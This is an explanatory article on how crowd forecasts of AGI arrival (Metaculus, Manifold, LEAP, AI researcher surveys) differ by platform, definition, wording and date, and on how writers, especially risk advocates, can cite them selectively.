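# Selective citation of crowd forecasts in debates about AI

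## What crowd forecasts about AI are and what counts as citing them selectively

A crowd forecast combines many people's predictions into one figure, usually a date or a probability. Forecasting websites, betting exchanges and research institutes publish such figures on elections, epidemics and wars. Several of the best known concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which broadly means human-level AI, though each source defines it differently. *Less Noise, More Truth*, from the forecasting website Metaculus, lists a question on the arrival of AGI among the site's most cited. The published figures differ, sometimes by decades, so people who disagree about AI can each find a genuine one that supports their view. Selective citation means quoting a favourable figure while leaving out comparable figures that were available at the time and point the other way.

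In mid-2026 Metaculus gave 8 November 2030 as the date for "the first general AI system", based on forecasts from about 1,900 people. A campaigner for regulation could write that forecasters see an even chance of general AI by late 2030, so governments have about four years to pass safety laws. A venture capitalist could cite the same forecast to argue that a fund that waits for the next decade will miss the gains. Both would be reporting the number correctly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, makes the same point with a government official and a venture capitalist, who may accept identical forecasts and still weigh security risks against innovation differently. Using a number to support a cause is therefore ordinary argument, and whether the citation is selective depends on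 what else the writer could have quoted.

### How the figures come about

Anyone can sign up to Metaculus and enter a probability or, for a question about timing, a probability distribution over dates. The site combines these forecasts into a "community prediction". On a yes-or-no question, this is a weighted median, the value with half the weight on either side. In Metaculus's example, three forecasters at 80, 60 and 20 percent produce a community prediction of 60 percent, which drops to 50 percent when the middle forecaster withdraws. On a timing question, the site combines everyone's distributions into one and gives its median as the headline figure. The community prediction excludes forecasts by bots unless a user chooses to include them.

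Newer forecasts count for much more than older ones. With the standing forecasts ranked from oldest to newest, the nth has a weight proportional to e^√n. If all 1,900 forecasts on the general AI question still stood, the newest sixty or so would carry half the total weight. The headcount beside the date includes everyone who has ever taken part, so it gives little indication of how many people are determining the date today.

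Forecasters on Metaculus stake no money. Until late 2023 the site rewarded them mainly with points. It now uses a Baseline score, which compares a forecast with chance, and a Peer score, which compares it with other people's forecasts. Both are based on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so people do best on average by entering what they really believe. A forecast of 80 percent earns 68 on the Baseline score if the event happens and loses 132 if it does not. But the reward for AGI forecasts is small because, according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site averages scores over a question's whole scheduled life and counts the time after an early resolution as zero. The general AI question opened in August 2020 and closes in December 2199. If it resolved in November 2030, someone who had been exactly right since the first day would get about 6 percent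 of the full score.

Metaculus rejects the label "prediction market", but people often use it, as does Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, a reference page on the AGI question. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract that pays one dollar trades at 30 cents, the price implies a probability of roughly 30 percent. A trader who believes the chance is 50 percent has a reason to buy, and the buying pushes the price up.

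Manifold runs prediction markets with play money. Any user can create a market, and the creator normally decides how it resolves. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money. In early 2025, both offered contracts on whether OpenAI would announce that year that it had achieved AGI, priced at about 27 percent on Polymarket and 24 percent on Kalshi. A company can make such an announcement for commercial reasons, so even a well-priced contract is weak evidence of when AGI will arrive. Real-money traders must also lock up funds until a contract settles, which makes contracts with distant dates unattractive to them.

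Markets and Metaculus differ most in how much one confident person can move the figure. A commenter quoted in *Metaculus and medians* complained that Metaculus users can't choose how much to bet, so a person talking nonsense counts as much as an expert. The same post also includes the counterargument that a few absurd entries hardly affect a median when each person gets one vote. A market gives more weight to people who bet more, whether they do so because they know more, have more money or are stubborn.

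Research institutes invite chosen participants, ask them all the same written question within a few weeks, and publish a median for each group. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 (XPT) compared subject experts with superforecasters, people chosen for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-term world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. Readers can tell who answered and what definition they were given, but the figure isn't updated until the next survey.

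The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a panel of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to produce a forecast. He adds that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, so AI-generated forecasts are joining the human ones.

### What the two Metaculus questions ask

Metaculus has two main AGI questions, and both titles imply more than the resolution criteria require. These criteria, the written conditions for settling a question, call for a single unified system that can pass four tests.

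| | Weak AGI question ("weakly general") | Strong AGI question ("general") |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a text-only contest in which judges try to tell machine from human | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges actively try to unmask the machine |
| Language or knowledge | 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences whose pronouns can only be understood with common sense | 90% average accuracy on a set of exam questions across many subjects |
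| Mathematics or code | A score at the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | 90% of interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark, at the first attempt |
| Play or handiwork | All 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play | Assembly of a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from human-readable instructions |

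The strong question can resolve without anyone running these tests. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money copy of the question, reproduces three ways it can resolve: a demonstration of all four abilities, a credible statement by the developers that their system has them, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. The copy also keeps an older wording, which required at least 75 percent in every exam subject as well as the 90 percent average. By February 2026, the version stored by Longterm Wiki no longer included the 75 percent minimum. Forecasts taken from the question at different times can therefore refer to slightly different events.

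Most readers probably take AGI to mean a machine that can do nearly any job a person can do. By that standard, the tests are too easy in one respect. Every task on the list is short, so a system could complete them all and still fail at work that takes weeks. A small Manifold market on whether the strong question is too weak in this way, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, stood at 76 percent. That is slight evidence, since hardly anyone traded and the outcome depends on what the market's creator feels comfortable calling AGI.

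In other respects the tests are too hard. A system that could do all the world's office work but could not control a robot arm would fail the strong question's test. However capable a chatbot is, it reveals itself to a Turing test judge if company policy makes it refuse a question that any person would answer. Whether a system meets the weak question's condition on SAT papers depends on its training data, which developers seldom disclose.

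Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, but the community prediction does not show whether forecasters applied those criteria or their own idea of AGI. If enough of them went by the question's title, the figure is closer to an opinion about AGI than the criteria suggest, and it is also harder to score.

### Median, quartile and tail

A date such as November 2030 is one point on a wide distribution. In a February 2025 reading of the strong question, preserved on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the median was 4 April 2030. The crowd put a quarter of its probability before October 2026 and another quarter after April 2038, including 1.7 percent after the year 2199.

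A writer could truthfully report from this one reading a one-in-four chance of general AI by October 2026, an even chance by April 2030, or a one-in-four chance that it will arrive after April 2038. The period between the quartiles, October 2026 to April 2038, covers only half the probability, so a writer who presents it as "the range" of expert opinion overstates the crowd's confidence.

A long tail affects an average more than a median. Moving that last 1.7 percent from 2199 to 2030 would bring the average date forward by almost three years and barely shift the median. Manifold's copy of the question displays an "expected" year, which is an average, so it is not directly comparable with the Metaculus date even where the criteria match. The weak question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), also has a long tail. In July 2025 it had a median of May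 2027 and 1.5 percent of the probability beyond 2200.

Forecasts of danger are usually probabilities, which writers can slant through wording, much as they can slant a date forecast through their choice of quartile. In mid-2026 the Metaculus community prediction, from 168 forecasters, was a 1 percent chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. A writer could describe that same forecast as "only 1 percent" or as "a one-in-a-hundred chance that everyone dies."

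### The five choices

Anyone who cites a crowd forecast about AGI chooses a platform, a question, a group of forecasters, a point in the forecast distribution and a date. Writers often make these choices without noticing, by taking the first number a search turns up.

The platform determines whose views count and how heavily, and it usually has its own definition of AGI. In April 2025 Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* and its sister markets gave a 19 percent chance of AGI before 2027 and 34 percent before 2028. They loosely described AGI as the ability to perform any intellectual task a human can, without requiring a system to assemble a model car or pass an exam.

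A forecast can depend more on the question than on the platform. In mid-2026, the forecast was September 2027 for the weak AGI question and November 2030 for the strong one, on the same website and with about the same number of forecasters. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers with a wider gap, in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

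Some groups fairly consistently expect faster AI progress than others. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts about the preceding 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public expected the slowest progress, AI experts somewhat faster, and the heads of AI companies the fastest. A writer can therefore favour early or late dates just by choosing whose expertise is relevant, and can defend either choice.

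The date of reading is the easiest choice to overlook, because an old figure looks just like a new one. In February 2026, the strong question's median was April 2033. By the middle of that year, it had moved about two and a half years earlier. A citation of Metaculus without a date could refer to either figure.

### A test for selective citation

A text cites a crowd forecast selectively if it leaves out comparable figures that existed when the author wrote and supported the opposite conclusion. Quoting only some forecasts is not enough to make a text selective, since no sentence can quote them all. The same test applies whether the author is hopeful, fearful or skeptical about AI.

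The main difficulty in applying the test is deciding whether two forecasts are comparable. LEAP's survey of April and May 2026 defined AGI as a system that surpasses the top tenth of experts on 90 percent of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the survey's median forecast was 2050. Suppose a newspaper column in July 2026 cited Metaculus to say that forecasters expect AGI around 2030, but gave no definition. This would count as selective citation, because the column omitted LEAP's forecast, which was published on 2 June and put AGI twenty years later. A column that gave 2050 and omitted Metaculus would count too. If the first column had spelled out the four Metaculus tests and claimed nothing about AGI in general, the LEAP figure would concern a different question and omitting it would not be a fault. A column from May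 2026 could not have cited the LEAP figure, because it had not yet been published.

A forecast "pointed the other way" if it counts against the conclusion that the text draws. If an author argues that AGI could arrive before a new law takes effect, a later median weakens the argument and belongs in the text. The reader doesn't need a second early median. An author who mentions the contrary figure and explains why it deserves less weight has not omitted it, even if the explanation is poor.

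The test cannot establish intent. The writer may never have heard of LEAP, may have copied the number from a colleague, or may have cut a second figure to fit the page. Without further evidence, such as a draft or an admission, we can only suspect that someone chose a number because it suited them. The test also cannot show which forecast is more accurate, and a selectively cited figure may turn out to be right. Nor can it show how common the practice is. A handful of cases from one camp proves that some of its members cite selectively, but showing that it has more such members than its opponents do would require sampling texts from every camp by the same method.

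### Who quotes the figures

Four groups quote crowd forecasts often enough to deserve separate treatment, and they are best distinguished by what they argue. Risk advocates hold that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, perhaps soon, and that governments and developers should act before it arrives. Some also produce forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), in which all the authors expect that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. That is the judgement of a few colleagues with a shared model, so it is wrong to call it a crowd forecast.

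Accelerationists argue that faster AI development will do more good than harm and that restrictions do more harm than they prevent. Investors and AI companies argue that the technology will repay the money going into it, and an early date for AGI helps their case. Not all the dates they give are crowd forecasts. The investor Nathan Benaich, for example, closed the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027" and, as Lee points out, gave no definition by which to score it. Critics and sceptics argue that AGI is distant or too vague to forecast, or that talk of it draws attention away from harms that AI already causes.

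Many people fit none of these descriptions, including most of the forecasters and many journalists who only want a number to cite. The labels describe arguments, so one person can fit several. A chief executive can warn of catastrophe and raise capital in the same month, and a critic of AGI forecasts may want stricter regulation than some risk advocates do.

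## How far the figure moves with the source, the wording and the date

In late 2026, a writer looking for a date for AGI could find one median in 2027 and another in 2116, both from respectable sources. Neither of the two Metaculus questions had resolved when last checked. LEAP's figures from spring 2026 appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still described that survey as the most recent large one.

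| Source and time of reading | What has to happen | Who answered | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weak question, between late July and late October 2026 | One system passes four short tests, including SAT mathematics and an Atari game | About 1,800 volunteers | 3 September 2027 |
| Metaculus, strong question, after 10 November 2026 | One system passes four harder tests, including the assembly of a model car | About 1,900 volunteers | 15 April 2030 |
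| Manifold, copy of the strong question, about April 2026 | Nearly the same | 23 play-money traders | 2036 (an average, not a median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that a commercial system beats top-tenth professionals at 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the human cost | Superforecasters | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
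| The same | The same | Experts | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Researcher survey, October 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | AI researchers | 2047 |
| The same | Machines can take over every occupation | AI researchers | 2116 |

The real-money contracts of early 2025 have no row, because they covered a single year and imply no median date.

Differing definitions account for much of the 88-year gap between the top and bottom rows. Lee observes that a strict definition of AGI gives a later date, while a loose one lets people claim that AGI is already here, so the choice of definition largely determines the conclusion.

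But definitions may not explain everything. LEAP's definition of AGI doesn't require a body, whereas the strong Metaculus question requires assembling a model car, yet LEAP's experts expect AGI twenty years later than the Metaculus crowd does. One reason may be breadth, since LEAP's system has to beat good professionals in every desk job and the Metaculus tests are short. Timing may also contribute, because LEAP's panel answered in spring, and the Metaculus median was still September 2032 in mid-March. The remaining difference may come from the forecasters themselves. Sarma et al. note that even colleagues with the same training and data often disagree widely about timelines. To measure how much the choice of group matters, someone would have to put both questions to the same people.

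LEAP's figure of 2050 is also conditional. The panel first gave a probability that, at some point before 2100, most panellists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80 percent. The experts then gave dates on the assumption that this happens: a 25 percent chance by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. For an even chance overall, the conditional probability has to reach 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5 percent, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. That puts the unconditional date at about 2058, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the condition and gives a date about eight years earlier. The calculation is rough, because it treats group medians as if one person had given them all.

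### The strong question from 2020 to 2026

The strong question has kept roughly the same criteria since it opened in August 2020, so its history shows how much the figure changes with the date of reading while the platform and question stay the same. Its early figures come from 80,000 Hours' review of forecasts, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, and The Decoder's 2023 news report, *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. 80,000 Hours is a careers organisation that encourages people to work on risks from AI. Its article based on a podcast episode (80,000 Hours, 2026) supplies the readings for the start of 2025 and a year later. The rest come from stored copies of the question.

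| When read | Median for strong AGI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 ("50 years away") | 80,000 Hours |
| 2022 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 2023 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | 80,000 Hours |
| About August 2025 | August 2033 | Metaculus |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| About January 2026 | November 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
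| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| Between late July and late October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |
| After 10 November 2026 | 15 April 2030 | Metaculus |

In January 2026 it was true both that the crowd's forecast date for AGI had moved more than 35 years earlier since 2020 and that it had moved more than two years later since the start of 2025. A text that used only one of these facts to argue that AGI was getting closer, or further away, would have been selective by the test set out earlier. *Shrinking AGI timelines* gave both in February 2026, reporting the fall from 50 years away and then a rise of two years in the past year. By December the second statement was out of date, because the crowd had reversed the whole delay and moved its forecast another fifteen months earlier. A sceptic who still quotes the 2025 delay without mentioning the reversal is making the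 same kind of omission as an advocate who left out the delay in January.

The figure of 2070 is a dramatic but weak starting point because it dates from the question's first four months, when the crowd was presumably much smaller than it is now. Most of the fall since then came in a single year, between the 2022 and 2023 readings, when the median dropped by about 26 years. In the more than three years since, every reading in the table has been between April 2030 and November 2033. A line drawn from 2070 to 2030 therefore wrongly suggests a steady decline.

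Writers can make the fall look even larger by counting the years that remain. The median was 50 years away in 2020 and is less than three and a half years away now, a drop of more than 46 years. Six of those years would have passed even if no forecaster had changed their mind. Sarma and colleagues use this kind of count when they describe a shift from 50 years to five. The count is right for planning around the time left, but it exaggerates how far opinion has moved.

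One median does not fit the series. A copy of the strong question stored by February 2025 gives a median of 4 April 2030, fifteen months earlier than the July 2031 that 80,000 Hours reports for the start of that year. The copy is undated, and Metaculus may have produced it well before anyone stored it. If its median is right for early 2025, the crowd's median moved later by more than three and a half years during 2025, instead of by a little over two.

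The quartiles and the median moved by different amounts. In late October 2025 the crowd put a quarter of its probability before 13 October 2028 and a quarter after June 2045. By mid-2026, those dates were 26 March 2028 and October 2036. The early quartile had moved by less than seven months, the median by two years and seven months, and the late quartile by almost nine years. So the crowd hardly changed its view of how soon AGI might come, but became much less inclined to think it would take decades. Someone who tracked only the early quartile would have seen little change.

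The weak question's median has moved differently from the strong question's. It stood at October 2042 in 2022 and at January 2026 a year later, according to The Decoder. Since then it has mostly moved later, to 11 December 2026 in Metaculus's reading from about the end of 2024 and to 17 October 2027 in the one from October 2025. By mid-2026 it had moved only six weeks earlier again, while the strong median had moved more than two and a half years earlier. A writer who starts from 2023 can say that Metaculus's AGI forecast has moved twenty months later, using the weak question, or eighteen months earlier, using the strong one. The weak question may now depend less on what AI can do than on whether anybody runs its peculiar set of tests.

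### Whether the movement reflects evidence

If forecasters change their date because they have learned something, the newest figure is the best one, and quoting it is hardly selective. 80,000 Hours gives reasons of this kind for forecasts moving later in 2025. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, caused great excitement when they appeared in late 2024. Over the following year, people saw that training on mathematics and code did not make these models good at errands such as booking a flight. They also learned that more than two-thirds of the improvement had come from letting the models work longer on each problem, which is too expensive to scale up in the same way again.

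The same article also gives grounds for doubt. Its narrator is not confident in this reasoning, because AI companies have repeatedly found something new to scale up when an old method ran out. An index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks, also showed the best models improving about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The crowd's date was therefore moving later while measured progress was, if anything, speeding up. The series of medians doesn't show whether forecasters were anticipating limits that the index could not yet measure or following the mood of the industry, which 80,000 Hours thinks the Metaculus figure fairly reflected.

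Forecasts built on an explicit model can move as quickly, though readers can see why. Lee recounts that in April 2026 two members of the AI Futures Project revised their median dates for an AI able to take over a laboratory's coding. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. These shifts of about a year and a half came mainly from cutting their estimate of how long it takes for the length of task AI can complete to double, from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5.

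### What the wording does

The best-known wording effect in AGI forecasting comes from the researcher survey by Grace and colleagues. One set of questions asked when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The answers gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and an even chance by 2047. Another set asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, and the answers gave a 10 percent chance by 2037 and an even chance by 2116.

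These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply can also do every job. The second milestone should therefore arrive no later than the first, yet the researchers as a group put it 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. The questions also differed in other ways. The one about occupations first took respondents through particular jobs, which may have reminded them how much a surgeon or a lorry driver does. Only the one about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The experiment therefore shows that the wording and preceding questions together have a large effect, but not how much of it is due to the word "occupation."

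An article can present either median date, 2047 for tasks or 2116 for occupations, as "what AI researchers expect." A writer who wants urgency can instead quote the one-in-ten chance by 2027. The survey's age also matters, because the forecasts can change quickly. In the previous edition, a year earlier, the medians were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, so one year brought them forward by 13 and 48 years. An article from late 2026 that quotes 2047 as current expert opinion relies on answers that are three years old.

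Sarma and colleagues report that a question's framing can also shift estimates by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition of AGI stays the same. For example, a survey can ask for the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, or it can give a year and ask how likely AGI is by then. The two forms should produce matching answers, but in the researcher surveys the second tends to give later dates.

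Estimates of the probability of catastrophe can be even more sensitive to how the question is asked. In a public survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5 percent. When the institute asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and listed the odds of some rare events, such as a lightning strike, for comparison, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

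The odds format came with examples and the percentage format did not, so the result does not show whether the format or the examples caused the difference. Both probably contributed. A person who has no real estimate and writes "5 percent" may mean only that extinction is unlikely but possible, while reading the odds of being struck by lightning nudges people towards very small numbers. Neither answer looks like a settled belief. The effect is probably much smaller for AGI dates, because people have far more trouble with tiny probabilities than with years. But a campaigner who reports that the public sees a one-in-twenty chance of extinction and an opponent who reports one in 15 million would both be quoting the institute's data correctly.

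A forecast's meaning can also change when it is reworded in a report. In LEAP's first wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI's development. The experts' average answer was 23 percent, which the institute presented in November 2025 as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to get 55 percent of the vote may be almost certain that she will win. The institute corrected its report within weeks. Its later question on AGI avoids the problem because panellists give the probability that more than half the panel will agree.

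### The arithmetic of picking

Even if every source used the same definition and wording, people could still choose which date to cite. Suppose eight sources each publish a median date for the same event, and the dates vary like independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of five years. About two-thirds of the dates would then fall within five years of the mean, which is fairly close agreement for a subject like this.

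A writer who wants an early date quotes the earliest of the eight, and an opponent quotes the latest. For *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected value of the largest is

E(*n*) = *n* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1) d*x*,

where the integral runs over all values of *x*, φ is the height of the bell curve at *x* and Φ is the probability that a single draw falls below *x*. For eight draws this comes to 1.42 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of five years, the latest date lies on average 7.1 years after the centre, and by symmetry the earliest lies 7.1 years before it. The two writers end up about 14 years apart without a false statement from either.

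The gap grows slowly with the number of sources, from 5.6 years with two to 10.3 with four, 14.2 with eight and 17.7 with sixteen. A writer therefore gets much of the benefit from comparing just two or three figures. This can also happen unintentionally. Someone who looks up several forecasts and repeats the one that seems most sensible will drift towards the same extreme if "sensible" means close to what they already believed. A reader who knew that a date was the earliest of eight could add seven years to estimate the centre, but readers can't tell from a lone date in an article how many others the author saw.

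The 14-year gap depends on the assumptions, and the five-year figure is only an illustration. Independence is doubtful, because the sources react to the same news and some people forecast on several of them. An error shared by all eight sources shifts every date equally without widening the gap. If each date has a standard deviation of five years but every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the expected gap is multiplied by √(1 − 0.5), which reduces it to about ten years. If five years is instead the observed spread among the dates, it already reflects the correlation, and the expected gap remains 14 years.

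The bell curve is also too symmetrical. AGI can't arrive much sooner than now but could arrive very late, so forecasts can spread further on the late side. In the table of current figures, the middle value is 2047, the earliest is about 19 years before that, and the latest is 69 years after it. Someone who wants to cite a late date can usually find one further from the middle than someone who wants an early date.

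That table also uses more than one definition, so its extremes lie much further apart than 14 years. Even without the figure of 2116, the dates run from 2027 to 2050. Writers can widen the gap by also choosing which point in the distribution to quote. One could quote the Metaculus crowd's 25% chance of a date before late March 2028 on the strong question. Another could quote LEAP's experts, who see a 25% chance that AGI will come after 2065, assuming it comes this century. Those two dates are 37 years apart, and both writers could describe their figure as "a one-in-four chance."

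## How people who warn of AI risk quote crowd forecasts

Risk advocates have the most to gain from an early date, because a danger three years away calls for faster action than one thirty years away. Some have quoted crowd forecasts carelessly or one-sidedly, while others have reported figures that weakened their own case.

### A Metaculus date in a climate report

In a 2022 report on climate change, a longtermist (someone who gives great moral weight to the far future) wrote that forecasters on Metaculus expected AI systems "better than humans at all relevant tasks" in 2042. A reader asked online how this followed from the Metaculus question's criteria. The author had assumed that this was what artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant, agreed that the criteria did not say so explicitly, and asked whether to change the report.

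The reader replied that it depended on how closely forecasters follow the written criteria rather than the question's "vibe". The reader expected the criteria to matter a lot and wanted a more careful sentence. Someone could believe that the gap between the criteria and the everyday idea of AGI is small, but they would need an argument for that beyond the forecast itself.

The reader was right about the criteria, since neither of the main Metaculus questions mentions all relevant tasks. It isn't even clear from the date which of the two the author had in mind. The Decoder's readings for 2022 were October 2042 for the weak question and mid-2057 for the strong one, but the strong median had come forward to 2040 by the end of that October, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

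The new wording also changed which other forecasts were comparable. "Better than humans at all relevant tasks" is close to the milestone in Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers, which had a median forecast of 2060 in its 2022 edition. Readers who took the sentence literally got a date eighteen years earlier than the researchers' median for much the same event.

The author mislabelled a forecast, which is a different fault from leaving one out. To call it selective citation as well, we would need to know that the survey results were already public and that a later date would have hurt the report's argument. The author was willing to correct the sentence, which suggests an honest misunderstanding.

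### "Weak AGI in 2 years"

On 24 March 2023, ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Leong (2023) posted *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Leong reported that the forecast date was a little over two years away on the weak AGI question and about ten years away on the strong one. He linked to both questions, warned that Metaculus isn't fully reliable and advised readers to look at other sources. But he also called the figures "concerning" and suggested that they might be the "fire alarm" for AGI, a signal that makes it socially acceptable to act on the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had argued that no such signal would come.

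Other forecasts available that month were much later. In a review of AI timelines, Epoch AI reported a median of 2052 from the model it found most convincing of those that reason from how AI works, and later dates from models that rely on general historical patterns. The researchers' median was 2060. But there was also some support for early dates. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record, put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 31 percent. XPT superforecasters had given about a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. They had answered by October 2022, but their forecasts only became public later in 2023, so Leong can't be blamed for leaving them out.

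The post is a mild case of selective citation. Leong quoted both Metaculus questions, including the less alarming one, and presented the post as a quick update on one site's figures. If it had ended there, the dates from other sources would not have been relevant. But the remark about a fire alarm made it a claim about AGI in general, without defining the term, and the medians of 2052 and 2060 counted against that claim. Readers who saw the advice to check other sources did not learn from it that those sources gave dates decades later.

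Commenters supplied much of the missing information within two days. Erich Grunewald copied out the four tests and pointed out that the forecast is about those tests, regardless of the question's title. David Mathers added that the tests matter little in themselves. People presume that a system able to pass them could also transform the economy or science, but the criteria don't require that.

Guy Raveh downvoted the post because he thought Metaculus's AGI forecasts were no better than tossing a coin to choose between two periods. Vasco Grilo supplied Brier scores that may have prompted such doubts. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. A year before AI questions resolved, the community prediction scored 0.254 on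 them, compared with 0.145 for questions on all subjects.

Those scores support Raveh less than they seem to. They cover only thirteen AI questions, all with yes-or-no answers, and are weak evidence about forecasts of a date ten years away. On the same thirteen questions, a separate Metaculus forecast that gave more weight to forecasters with good track records scored 0.107. Grilo himself did not think it was obvious that readers should ignore the site's AI forecasts.

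Another commenter, titotal, predicted no AGI for at least ten years and an AI bubble that would form and then burst or fade. In November 2025, a forum user returned to say that the prediction still looked good. By then the date for weak AGI in Leong's title had passed and the question was still open, but titotal's prediction had more than seven years left.

### Should the 10 percent date be the headline?

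Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global pause on AGI development, argued in *AGI x-risk timelines* (2022) and an updated version, *AI Risk timelines* (2026), that the headline figure should be the year by which AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving, rather than the median. If AGI could kill everyone, safeguards have to be in place before it arrives, and a plan that aims for the median date has an even chance of being too late. Colbourn adapts an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw a 10 percent chance that an alien spacecraft was about to land, nobody would wait for the odds to reach 50 percent before preparing.

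80,000 Hours similarly argues that a lack of consensus among experts doesn't make a risk acceptable. Its example is boarding a plane that 30 percent of experts say will explode and 70 percent say won't.

A simple calculation shows when this reasoning works. Suppose each year that safeguards are ready too early costs *a*, and each year that they are late costs *b*. Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that AGI arrives by date *t*. The expected cost is lowest if the safeguards are ready at the date where

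*F*(*t*) = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

The best date to plan for is the median if being early and being late are equally bad, but if being late is nine times as bad, it is the date by which the forecast gives a 10 percent chance of arrival. Colbourn is right that someone who plans around the median is treating the two mistakes as equally bad, which few people would do if one of them might lead to extinction.

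But the calculation doesn't always lead to the 10 percent date. If being late is a thousand times worse than being early, the target becomes the date by which the chance is only 0.1 percent, which may already have passed. Someone who thinks premature regulation would do nine times as much damage as late regulation can use the same calculation to justify the 90 percent date. People on each side could then headline the tail they prefer and describe that choice as prudent. The choice of deadline depends on values as well as on the forecast, and readers who see only the deadline can't separate the two.

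Quoting the 10 percent date instead of the median can greatly change the message. In the 2023 researcher survey, the 10 percent date is 20 years earlier than the median for machines outperforming humans at every task, and 79 years earlier for the automation of every occupation.

The tail of a crowd forecast is also harder to interpret than the middle, because an aggregate of 10 percent doesn't show how many people believe that figure. If forecasters with a fifth of the weight give AGI a 50 percent chance by some date and the rest give it none, Metaculus's combined figure is 10 percent. When Marcus Abramovitch replied to the 2026 post that the chance of AGI that year was no more than 10 percent in his view, Colbourn answered that "a lot of informed people" thought otherwise, and cited an aggregate of forecasts.

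Such a headline is also hard to disprove. If the chance of AGI really were 10 percent every year, the probability of seven years without it would still be 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent. A campaigner could therefore announce a 10 percent chance "this year" every January for seven years without being clearly wrong.

The 10 percent date may be more useful than the median for someone deciding when a treaty has to be in force. But it can mislead people when it appears alone as the answer to when AGI will come.

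Something similar happened with *AI 2027*, which is a scenario by the AI Futures Project rather than a crowd forecast. According to 80,000 Hours, when the scenario came out, its writers expected an AI with superhuman coding ability about a year and a half later than in their story. Newspapers later covered changes in the group's dates, in one case as an expert delaying humanity's possible destruction. The group replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the articles contained substantial errors. The year in the title may have encouraged people to read the scenario as a prediction for 2027.

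#### Colbourn's evidence in 2022 and 2026

In the 2022 post, Colbourn claimed an "increasingly broad consensus" that AGI had at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within ten years. He cited Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation Open Philanthropy and estimated the chance at more than 10 percent within 14 years. He also mentioned conversations with people on a course about AI safety. A commenter objected that an estimate for 14 years doesn't establish the same chance within ten, and that one person's conclusion is not a consensus, however many experts he consulted.

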